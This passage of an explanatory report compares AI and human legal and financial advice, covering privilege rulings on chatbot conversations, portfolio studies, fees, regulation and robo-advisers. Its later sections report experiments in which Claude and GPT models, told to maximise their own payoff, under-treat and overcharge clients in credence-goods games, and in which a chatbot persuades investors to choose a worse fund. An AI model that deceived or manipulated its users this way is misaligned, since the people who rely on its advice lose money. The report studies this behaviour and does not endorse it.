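The firm achieves this by doing very little of what lawyers do. An unpaid invoice usually comes with documents, the law is simple, and much of the work is sending the right paperwork on time. Its clients are owed money, so it does not help the people who most often lose by default. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported a victory in June 2026, but one win is little evidence of quality. A useful test would compare what its clients recover after fees with what similar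 businesses recover through a solicitor or by themselves. Still, Garfield.Law shows that a cheap AI service can accept a law firm's duties, at least for work this routine.

### Whether chats with an AI are confidential

In the United States, hiring a lawyer also brings attorney-client privilege, which keeps an opponent from obtaining the client's confidential requests for advice. The separate work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. This protection is weaker because a court can order disclosure if the other side shows a substantial need.

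In the first prominent ruling on AI, Judge Jed Rakoff decided in February 2026 that prosecutors could read documents Bradley Heppner had prepared with Claude (Rakoff, 2026, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*). Heppner, the target of a federal fraud investigation, had lawyers, but he used Claude without any instruction from them to prepare 31 documents analysing his legal position, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

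The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that Claude is not a lawyer and "that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege". The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to third parties, including the government. The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, and giving them the results afterwards did not help him.

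Rakoff said the result could be different when a lawyer directs the work. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* quotes his comment that Claude might then have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent". A client whose lawyer sets up the tool and tells them what to ask may therefore have a better claim to privilege than one who uses the same model alone.

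On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a federal court in Michigan protected the chats of a plaintiff who was representing herself with ChatGPT's help. The court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* treated her materials as work product. A party gives up that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The court said that typing something into ChatGPT was not such a disclosure because AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*.

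Stanford Law School's article reconciles the two rulings by noting that Warner was acting as her own lawyer. That explains those two cases but not a later one from Texas, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, in which a judge privately read the ChatGPT conversations of a representative of one of the companies and protected most of them. Companies normally have to appear in court through a lawyer, so self-representation cannot explain the result. The court said it disagreed with *Heppner*, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable*.

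Most of the later rulings favour protection. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado reasoned that people keep some expectation of privacy when their information passes through another company's system. Another court followed it in *Tym v. Cerno*, though only "at this time and for this case". The law firm Jones Walker lists a New York state decision, *Assini v. Hayward*, as another ruling for protection. The Texas Lawbook gives a good reason to prefer this view to Rakoff's. Email and cloud storage companies also reserve the right to disclose data, so his reasoning would leave almost nothing prepared on a computer protected.

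These rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit, so they probably don't protect a person who asks a chatbot whether a tax deduction is legal when no dispute is expected. They also do not extend attorney-client privilege to chatbots. Even within a lawsuit, the protection can be incomplete. The Texas court required the plaintiff to disclose which of the other side's documents it had shared with ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026).

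The motions Dela Torre drafted with ChatGPT after firing her lawyers resemble the materials protected in *Warner*. Her lawyer's letters were privileged, but she may have waived that privilege by uploading them to a consumer chatbot. Nippon's complaint describes her question and ChatGPT's reply in some detail, so her opponent already has at least part of that conversation.

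## Financial advice from chatbots and from regulated advisers

Financial advice is easier to value than medical or legal advice, because the fee and the result are both sums of money. There is also plenty of evidence about human advisers, much of it unflattering. Chatbots generally recommend sensible portfolios and savings plans for less than any adviser could charge, but their users don't get the duties and compensation that come with regulated advice. Robo-advisers, an older kind of automated service, show that software can provide advice under those duties.

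### The same clients for advisers and AI

Ylva Baeckström of King's Business School and Roman Matkovskyy of Rennes School of Business gave 190 professional advisers descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients. For each client, the adviser chose one of seven portfolios, numbered from 1 (lowest risk and expected return) to 7 (highest). Nine LLMs, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, did the same task. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises the published results.

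*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covers only GPT-4o and a small Gemini model but describes the advisers in more detail. They worked in private banking in Western Europe and had an average of 11.5 years' experience. They answered in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did, so the two sets of answers may reflect different market conditions. The client descriptions covered age, income, spending, wealth and investment experience, but the advisers had to judge for themselves how much risk each client would accept.

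The advisers tended to project their own preferences onto clients. An adviser who kept 31 percentage points more of their own money in shares than the average adviser had real clients who held about 5 points more in shares. Some of that could come from clients choosing like-minded advisers, but this can't explain the projection onto fictional clients, because every adviser saw the same ten. For the fictional clients, projection appeared only at the risky end. Advisers whose own investments were riskier by one standard deviation had 31% higher odds of recommending portfolio 6 or 7, and 49% higher odds of recommending portfolio 7. Older and more experienced advisers projected less onto their real clients.

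An LLM has no savings of its own to influence its advice, but Gemini's recommendations followed an adviser's personal portfolio when the prompt described that portfolio and told Gemini to answer as the adviser. GPT-4o's recommendations did not, and Gemini's stopped doing so when the researchers removed the details. Few consumers would put such details in a prompt, so this matters more to firms that give a chatbot a persona.

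Most of the AI configurations chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. In the earlier version of the study, the advisers' average choice was 3.68, compared with 3.50 for GPT-4o and 2.53 for Gemini when the prompt contained no adviser details. Among the nine models in the published study, some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of the advisers' choices. That configuration may still have differed from the advisers on individual clients, because the overall distribution can match even when different clients receive the risky portfolios.

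Nobody established which portfolio was right for each client. The advisers' average recommendation represents usual practice, which seems to partly reflect their own tastes, since they projected these onto clients. If a model recommends less risk than a private banker, either of them could be wrong.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy consider the caution a mistake because it gave investors little extra safety. In the 2025 version, moving down to the next safer portfolio lowered expected return by about 1.07 percentage points a year, while volatility (how much returns vary) fell by only about 0.35 points over a ten-year horizon. These figures depend on forecasts for each type of asset. Over a one-year horizon, the same forecasts make the safer portfolios more volatile than the riskier ones, the opposite of what investors normally expect, so the conclusion about safety needs testing with other forecasts.

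### What a 1% fee costs over 20 years

An investment of £100,000 in the average portfolio that the advisers recommended would grow to about £230,700 over 20 years, or about 4.27% a year. In the portfolio recommended by the most cautious AI configuration, it would grow to £189,100, or about 3.24% a year, which is £41,600 (18%) less.

This comparison leaves out the adviser's fee. If g is yearly growth and f is the yearly fee, the final value is

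100,000 × (1 + g − f)²⁰

| Advice | Yearly fee | Growth after fee | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adviser | None | 4.27% | £230,700 |
| Average adviser | 0.8% | 3.47% | £197,800 |
| Average adviser | 1% | 3.27% | £190,300 |
| Average adviser | 1.03% | 3.24% | £189,100 |
| Average adviser | 2% | 2.27% | £156,600 |
| Most cautious AI | None | 3.24% | £189,100 |

A 1% fee, which King's College London calls typical, costs the client £40,400, nearly a third of what the investment would have earned. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would have done better with the most cautious AI. At 1%, the result depends on how the adviser charges. If the adviser took 1% of the balance at the end of each year, the client would finish with about £188,700, slightly less than with the AI.

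The FCA's figures for a typical UK adviser, £2,000 in revenue from a client with £250,000, imply a fee of 0.8%. A client paying that fee would finish about £8,700 ahead of someone who followed the most cautious AI advice. But someone using the GPT-5.2 configuration whose advice resembled the advisers' would presumably finish with close to £230,700, about £40,000 more than a client who paid 1%. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice between AI and a human, and ordinary users have no easy way to tell which models give cautious advice and which give riskier advice.

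The calculation includes only the value of the portfolio choice. An adviser's fee may also pay for tax planning, paperwork, and a phone call that stops a client from selling everything in a crash. Someone using the AI has to buy the investments and hold them for 20 years without that help. The clients in the study were hypothetical and wealthy, and King's College London warns against treating the results as a reason to replace regulated advice with a general chatbot.

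Baeckström and Matkovskyy favour a hybrid in which AI drafts the advice and a qualified professional can override it. Clients may like this arrangement for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, the benefit of human involvement came largely from its emotional appeal rather than from a belief that the advice was better. A firm that adopts the hybrid should therefore check how often its professionals change the AI's draft and whether their changes improve it.

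### One answer with too much influence

The models' weak response to clients' circumstances is compatible with other research in which LLMs respond very strongly to what clients say about risk, because the King's descriptions left risk tolerance for the adviser to judge. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, use the term "heuristic collapse" for a model setting the share of stocks mainly from the client's stated risk tolerance and giving little weight to the rest of the client's situation. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a test of three models released this year, also found that risk tolerance had a large influence, along with how long the client planned to invest.

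Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how unreliable answers about risk tolerance affect the financial advice models give. They used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale. 41% gave a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven current models the profiles of 800 of the households twice, changing only the answer about risk.

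When the answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by at most 4.2 points. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients who answered 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, whatever their age or wealth.

A regulated adviser has to consider a client's capacity for loss as well as their willingness to take risk. A nervous 30-year-old with a secure job can probably recover from a bad year in the stock market, while a confident 64-year-old with small savings may not be able to. An adviser who relied only on how willing each client said they were to take risk would put the wrong one into stocks.

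Human advisers seem to make the opposite mistake. Bakshi and colleagues cite research by Rumpf and others in which an LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advice. *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), a study of Canadian households by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that advisers steered clients into similar portfolios regardless of their risk preferences or stage of life. The adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's. Human advice may therefore be less sensitive to risk tolerance because advisers sensibly weigh other facts, or because they pay little attention to the client.

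The models' problem may be fairly easy to reduce. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues had the chatbot ask one clarifying question about the risk answer. When the client then corrected the answer, the average swing in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still adjusted when the client confirmed a real change of mind. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study of 64 people, found that LLMs conducting a fuller interview often matched human advisers at drawing out preferences but had difficulty when a client's needs conflicted. As with advice about symptoms, the quality of the advice depends largely on whether the developer has designed the chatbot to ask questions.

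### A lifetime of following GPT-5.2

A chatbot's advice can also be compared with what people already do, as Choukhmane and colleagues did in simulations of GPT-5.2's advice based on prompts from ordinary US adults. Their theoretical standard was life cycle theory, in which people save and invest to keep their spending steady throughout life, even though their income rises, falls and eventually stops.

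The simulation followed 1,000 imaginary people from age 22. For each year of a person's life, the researchers took a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gave advice, and a second model converted the text into amounts to spend and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay, employment and market returns at random, which set the starting point for the next year.

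One simulated 26-year-old, with an after-tax income of $62,223 and savings of $24,380, asked how to go out more without sacrificing savings. The advice translated into spending $44,378 and investing $17,845, with about 70% of the investment in diversified stock funds.

Following such advice would change most respondents' finances considerably. A third of them owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year would typically retire with over $1 million. The advice also varied sensibly with the prompts. For instance, the recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher when respondents mentioned inflation or a recession.

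The large gains assume that people keep asking the chatbot for advice and follow it for decades. A single year of advice would raise stock ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points and could not make up for years without saving. InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026) reports an HSBC survey in which 57% of affluent US investors used AI for financial tasks, but only 7% named it as the biggest influence on their latest investment decision. Less affluent people with no adviser might rely on it more.

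### After a job loss and in retirement

GPT-5.2 advised large, unnecessary spending cuts after a job loss. When a simulated person's income fell by about half, it recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage. Under life cycle theory, spending would hardly fall, because people save largely for emergencies like this. Real households also cut their spending sharply after losing a job, so the advice would add little to what people do unaided, at a time when a good adviser could be especially useful.

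The AI model advised retirees to spend too little. More than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, a limit that matches a popular rule of thumb among human advisers. Under that limit, someone with $1 million would withdraw at most $40,000 a year. In the researchers' model, almost nobody should withdraw so little.

That standard may exaggerate the fault, because nobody in the simulation lives past 90 and the theoretical model omits any wish to leave money to children. A real retiree who could live to 98, or who wants to help a grandchild buy a house, has good reason to spend more slowly.

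Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated how patient a person would have to be for the advice to make sense. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, β, the weight a person gives to satisfaction next year relative to this year. It is normally slightly below 1. The value that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034. Someone with that value would care almost twice as much about satisfaction 20 years from now as about satisfaction today (1.034²⁰ ≈ 1.95), which few people do. The researchers suggest that the model may recommend high savings targets because people tend to fall short of them. If so, the advice could suit a typical user better than one who follows it exactly.

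With the researchers' fuller prompt, β fell to 0.99, and the share of withdrawals at or below 4% dropped to about 9% in the March version of the paper. Spending also fell less after a job loss. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's when it received the respondents' own prompts, so it has much the same weaknesses with ordinary users.

### Wealth gaps between groups of users

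If people's prompts affect the advice, those who write less informative prompts may end up poorer. Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation using prompts from one group of respondents at a time, with the same job losses and market returns for each group.

| Whose prompts | Compared with | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy | High financial literacy | $45,878 lower (4.1%) | Fewer stocks |
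| People who had not used AI for financial advice | Those who had | $99,797 lower (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $59,890 lower (4.1%) | Fewer stocks |

The researchers measured how much of the gender gap came from the model by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the 83% of prompts that did not mention gender. Prompts written by women led to a share of risky assets 0.92 percentage points lower than prompts written by men, regardless of the label. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the prompt. So about two-thirds of the difference came from what people asked and one-third from how the model responded to the stated gender.

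In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey gives an example of a typical prompt, in which the user asks only where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards. A chatbot could respond by asking about debts, income and emergency savings, which would help anyone who didn't know to mention them. The model's response to a user's stated gender is harder to judge. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some variation is reasonable because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. But a longer life is usually a reason to hold more stocks for growth, so life expectancy alone doesn't explain why a woman should hold fewer.

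Human advisers also treat men and women differently, and researchers attribute this to both what clients ask for and how advisers respond. The gaps in the table are small compared with the cost of advice. A 1% fee reduces the value of an investment by about 17% over 20 years, more than three times the roughly 5% gap between these groups by age 60.

### The record of human advisers

In Foerster and colleagues' Canadian study, the average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, including the cost of the funds. Advisers persuaded clients to take more risk, which raised their expected returns, but the fees cancelled out the gain.

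Conflicts of interest explain some of the expensive advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained actors to advisers in the Boston area, posing as clients with different portfolios and beliefs about investing. Advisers encouraged clients to chase high recent returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had cheap, diversified investments. Since the end of 2012, UK rules have banned fund companies from paying advisers commission for recommending retail investments. Advisers who charge a percentage of the money they manage still have a smaller conflict, because they earn less when a client uses savings to pay off a mortgage.

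Some advisers sincerely believe their bad advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers traded frequently and bought expensive funds in their personal accounts, just as they did in their clients' accounts. They kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they were not doing it just to win over clients. A duty of loyalty does little to fix this, because these advisers were already recommending what they thought was best. The advice Choukhmane and colleagues collected from GPT-5.2 was better in this respect, since it put most money into diversified funds.

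According to Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), about 7% of US advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards, but many found work at other advisory firms.

An AI company doesn't have to earn commission on the funds its chatbot recommends, but it could. GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 7% of its responses and iShares products in 3.4%, though hardly any users had mentioned either company. Choukhmane and colleagues do not suggest that anyone paid for those mentions, but such mentions would be valuable to a fund company. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that a chatbot that promotes the worse of two funds can persuade many people to choose it.

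### Duties, complaints and compensation

UK rules require an adviser to find out about a client's knowledge, finances, aims, risk tolerance and capacity for loss, and to recommend only what is suitable. In the United States, a registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty. A separate regulation, in effect since 2020, requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest when they recommend investments.

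Suppose a couple have saved £30,000 for a house deposit that they need in two years, and follow advice to put 65% of it into shares. Shares fall by 30%, and the couple lose £5,850. If a UK adviser recommended this without asking when they needed the money, the couple could complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to consumers and can order the firm to pay more than £400,000 in compensation. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 per person. If the money had been for a retirement 30 years away, the same advice might have been suitable, in which case the couple would get no compensation for the loss.

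If a general-purpose chatbot gave the couple the same advice, they could not use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. They would have to sue the chatbot's company. Its duty to them would be as uncertain as in the medical cases, and a lawyer would probably cost more than the £5,850.

| Source of advice | Duty to the client | Where to complain | If the firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulated adviser | Suitability and the client's best interests | Ombudsman | Compensation scheme, up to £85,000 |
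| US investment adviser | Fiduciary duty | Court or arbitration | No national scheme for bad advice |
| UK robo-adviser | Same as a UK regulated adviser | Ombudsman | Compensation scheme, up to £85,000 |
| US robo-adviser | Fiduciary duty | Court or arbitration | No national scheme for bad advice |
| General-purpose chatbot | Unsettled | The company, then court | None |

Nearly a third of the young investors in the FCA's survey did not know about this difference. They may take risks with a chatbot that they would avoid if they knew they would have to bear any loss themselves. An accurate warning next to the advice would help, but they would still have no one to claim compensation from.

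A company whose chatbot makes personal financial recommendations may already need a licence. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, because the newsletter gave every reader the same general commentary. A chatbot that recommends a particular fund to a user after reading about their income and savings doesn't fit that exception well. The company might still argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of investment advice.

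Clients of human advisers also have limited protection. In 2017 and 2018, nearly 8,000 members of the British Steel pension scheme gave up secure pensions, mostly on the recommendation of regulated advisers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) reports that 47% of the advice the FCA reviewed was unsuitable. Many members received compensation, but payout limits meant some recovered only part of their losses. Suitability rules did not prevent the bad advice, but they gave the regulator grounds to review thousands of cases and gave the steelworkers a way to recover money without each of them suing.

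Some evidence suggests that stricter duties also improve the advice itself. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi's *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019) compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in US states with different legal duties for brokers. A fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On the £100,000 in the earlier example, that would be worth roughly £11,000 over 20 years. This benefit is substantial but much smaller than the cost of a 1% fee, so the duty alone would not justify paying one.

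### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an automated service that asks a client to complete an online questionnaire, assigns them a portfolio of funds, and manages it. In the United States, many charge about 0.25% a year. If a robo-adviser charging that fee chose the average adviser's portfolio in the King's study, £100,000 would grow to about £219,900 in 20 years, nearly £30,000 more than with a 1% fee.

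US robo-advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and have the same fiduciary duty as human investment advisers. The SEC made this explicit in 2017 guidance, which also told firms to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information for suitable advice. A firm therefore cannot excuse a bad recommendation by saying the client never mentioned an important fact if a reasonable questionnaire would have asked for it. No such rule covers general-purpose chatbots, although advising without important facts about the user is one of their main weaknesses.

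The SEC has enforced these duties. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that they advertised as having no advisory fee. According to the SEC, the service kept part of each client's money in cash, which earned income for Schwab's bank. The SEC also found that the firm did not disclose that its own analysis showed this would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the money went into a fund for affected clients. The case is relevant to free chatbots because it shows that a service without a fee can still have a conflict of interest that costs its clients money, and that a regulator with authority over the firm can recover money for them.

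The evidence on quality is mostly favourable. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied clients of an Indian brokerage who gained access to an automated portfolio tool. Those who had owned only a few stocks became better diversified, and their returns varied less. Clients who were already well diversified gained little. Users also became less prone to common mistakes, such as selling investments that had risen while keeping those that had fallen.

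Robo-advisers also rebalance portfolios automatically. GPT-5.2 handled rebalancing badly, mostly advising people on where to put new savings instead. But a robo-adviser's short questionnaire gives a client little chance to explain an unusual situation, and Bakshi and colleagues note that different robo-advisers turn similar questionnaires into very different portfolios. Few robo-advisers could help a client decide whether to pay off a credit card before investing, which an LLM can discuss at length.

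A licensed firm could combine the two by using an LLM to interview the client and explain the plan, and conventional software to invest and rebalance the money. The firm would owe the client an adviser's duties for the whole service, much as Garfield.Law's solicitors answer for its debt claims. It would also have to pay for compliance, insurance and complaints. Robo-advisers already cover these costs while charging a fraction of a typical adviser's fee, so cost is not a convincing reason to offer AI financial advice without those duties.

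## Advice whose quality the client cannot judge

An adviser's legal duties matter most when clients cannot tell good advice from bad, because they cannot protect themselves by going elsewhere. Economists model this problem as a simple market for credence goods, and researchers have recently put LLMs into that market as both sellers and buyers. Other experiments have tested how easily a chatbot can talk people into a worse choice, and what people rely on when they cannot assess the advice.

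### A client, an expert and two treatments

In the standard model, a client has either a minor problem or a serious one, with equal probability, and only the expert can find out which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only a minor problem. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes both kinds. The client gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it fails, and pays the expert either way. A client who doesn't consult the expert gets 1.6.

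The expert can under-treat a serious problem with the cheap treatment, over-treat a minor one with the expensive treatment, or overcharge by providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

Suppose an expert posts a price of 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. An honest expert earns 2 on either, and the client ends up with 6 or 2, an average of 4. A dishonest expert gives everyone the cheap treatment but charges 8, earning 6 each time. The client ends up with 2 if the problem was minor and −8 if it was serious, an average of −3. Clients who expect this will stay away, although an honest deal would have left both sides better off.

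Competition can bring some of these clients back. If they expect the cheap treatment at the full price p, their average gain is 5 − p, which is at least 1.6 when p is 3.4 or less. If prices are whole numbers, competition lowers the price to 3. Clients then gain 2 on average and experts gain 1. Their total gain of 3 is half the 6 they would gain in an honest market, because nobody fixes the serious problems.

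In theory, either of two rules would solve the problem. Under liability, the expert has to fix the client's problem. Competing experts would charge everyone 5, which overcharges clients with minor problems, but clients still gain 5 on average. Under verifiability, clients can see which treatment they received and pay only for that. If the prices are 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. If they are 4 and 7, the cheap treatment is more profitable, so a shrewd client would expect to receive it whatever the problem.

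The model assumes that the expert always makes the right diagnosis at no cost. It therefore fits an adviser with a conflict of interest much better than it fits a chatbot that misses an emergency by mistake.

### How people behaved in the experiment

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Liability was crucial to how much of the possible gain people achieved, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

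Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, reproduce some of the figures from that experiment for comparison with LLMs. These are the results for competing sellers without liability:

| What clients could see | Serious problems under-treated | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 73% | 13% |
| Prices and the seller's identity | 64% | 14% |
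| Prices and the treatment given | 53% | 34% |
| All three | 36% | 46% |

Erlei and Meub conclude from these figures that verifiability strongly helps human markets. This is hard to reconcile with the original study's conclusion that the effect is "at best a minor" one, although that conclusion also covers markets without competition, which may explain part of the difference. Even on the more favourable reading, people who could see both the seller and the treatment lost more than half of the possible gain.

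Unlike many real clients, participants learned their payoff and could work out whether the treatment had failed. Reputation is probably an even weaker safeguard for clients who never find that out, at least when they can judge only from their own experience.

### Language models as experts and clients

Erlei ran the same market once per group, with four experts and four clients in each group, and replaced some or all of the players with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions called the two roles Player A and Player B. A short prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between the two players, or to maximise their combined payoff. A fourth version of the prompt gave no objective.

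When Claude played every role, all clients approached an expert if experts were liable, and none did otherwise. The distrust was mostly justified, since Claude usually planned to cheat when it had no stated objective and nearly always did when told to maximise its own payoff. Telling it to maximise the combined payoff made its choice of treatment honest, but clients could not see that instruction and still stayed away.

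Human experts were more honest. About 70% did not intend to cheat any client, even though they would never meet the same client again. In another experiment, human clients dealt with a self-interested Claude that earned money for a human owner.

| | Human experts | Self-interested Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who approached, no rules | 66% | 44–50% |
| Clients who approached, liability | 78% | 77–78% |
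| Share of maximum income, no rules | 61% | 37–38% |
| Share of maximum income, liability | 84% | 83–84% |

Without rules, each group of four clients earned between −0.8 and 3.6 from the AI experts, but would have earned 6.4 by staying away. The range covers versions of Claude with and without data from earlier markets.

Liability guaranteed clients adequate treatment and removed the difference in efficiency, but it did not guarantee them a fair price or the larger share of the gains. Claude without extra data charged 8, so its clients earned 7.6 per group and its owners 12.4, while clients of human experts earned 10.1 and the experts 5.2.

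Erlei and Meub used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for both the experts and the clients, and let some groups play for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and nearly all the clients were buying after a few rounds. But the AI clients looked mainly at the price and did not work out which treatment would earn the expert the most. Experts with a selfish objective continued to under-treat almost every serious problem.

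Being able to recognise an expert from earlier rounds did not reliably protect the AI clients either. With selfish experts and no limits on charging, each group of clients earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise experts and 160 when they could not. They would have earned 102 by staying away throughout. When the experts had no stated objective, recognition instead raised clients' earnings from 103 to 184. An AI agent sent to choose an adviser may therefore not learn from being cheated.

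These results are less relevant to ordinary chatbots than to businesses that sell treatments, legal work or investments and let an AI decide what each customer needs. The experiments do not show that an ordinary chatbot secretly tries to cheat its users, because the prompts told the models to act as participants in a game and find a strategy, and only payoffs were at stake. A free chatbot also does not earn more by recommending rest instead of a hospital visit.

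### When a disclosed objective can replace trust

Clients can be shown an AI's instructions, although they cannot see a human expert's motives. In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could let Claude set prices and choose treatments on their behalf, and most did. When experts could also choose Claude's objective, they most often told it to maximise their own payoff or the combined payoff. Some clients could see which objective the expert had chosen.

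With no other rules in force, 80% of clients approached an expert when they could see the objectives of the experts' AIs, compared with 66% when they could not. Disclosure cut the share choosing an expert with a self-interested AI from 53% to 11%, and raised the share choosing one whose AI maximised the combined payoff from 20% to 58%. The market achieved 74% of its maximum income with disclosure and 52% without it. Disclosure produced a good part, but not all, of the benefit of liability.

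It worked because the objective determines which treatment the AI prefers. Fixing a serious problem creates 10 at a cost of 6, a net gain of 4 for the two players together, while the cheap treatment would waste 2. An AI that maximises the combined payoff will choose the expensive treatment, so the client does not have to trust the expert's character. Such an AI may still overcharge, because a higher price only moves money from the client to the expert. In the all-Claude markets with liability, it overcharged 92% of the time when it could.

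Disclosure would not work if experts could lie about the instructions. Clients in the experiment saw the real ones, but on an open market every seller would claim to put the client first, so clients could not use the claim to tell sellers apart. When there were no other rules, experts earned the most if their self-interest was hidden, so they had a reason to conceal it. Someone independent would have to confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use.

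The instructions also have to control what the AI does. When clients could see the treatment, Claude under-treated about half of the serious problems even though its prompt told it to care only about fairness. Both training and the prompt affect a commercial chatbot's behaviour, so publishing the prompt would reveal only part of the objective. A statement of good intentions would not have helped the asthma patient whom ChatGPT Health told to wait, because that advice was a mistake in judgement.

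### A chatbot that promotes one of two funds

In an experiment at the University of Bayreuth, Greubel and colleagues tested how much a hidden objective can affect a financial choice. They asked people to choose between two funds that followed the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 on each purchase and 3% of the final value.

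The better fund depended on how much a person had already decided to invest in each of six periods. Of each 50 invested, fund A leaves 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 after both fees and fund B leaves 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. Of each 100, fund A leaves 89.2 and fund B leaves 91.2. Changes in the index multiply both amounts equally, so they don't affect which fund pays more. The choice therefore has a correct answer for each person, however cautious they are, which is rare for financial advice.

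The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote one randomly chosen fund, but did not supply any arguments. In one version, they presented it as the bank's chatbot and told investors that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on the investors' choice. Other investors chatted with a human adviser who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund. These advisers were either ordinary participants or people who reported working as financial advisers.

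| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that figure by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on which fund it promoted. Lay advisers also influenced people in both directions, but less. Professionals' influence was closer to the chatbot's, and their success in promoting the worse fund was not significantly different from the chatbots' combined result. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so that comparison is uncertain.

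Bad advice misled even people who could choose well alone. Among those who had decided to invest larger amounts, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Those investing smaller amounts had the most to gain from good advice. Only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 74% to 86% when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

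The warning about the bank's bonus made no detectable difference. It may have been too vague to use, because it did not identify which fund would earn the bonus, so investors could not tell which way to correct for the bias. Many real disclosures share this weakness. Greubel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves.

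Longer conversations do not explain the chatbots' advantage, since most investors sent a single message to either kind of adviser. Humans and chatbots used similar arguments, mostly about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the persuasiveness of the chatbots' side of the conversations at 6.2 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for the humans' side, and those ratings accounted for much of the difference in influence. A model is not an ideal judge of its own writing, but a model from another company gave similar results.

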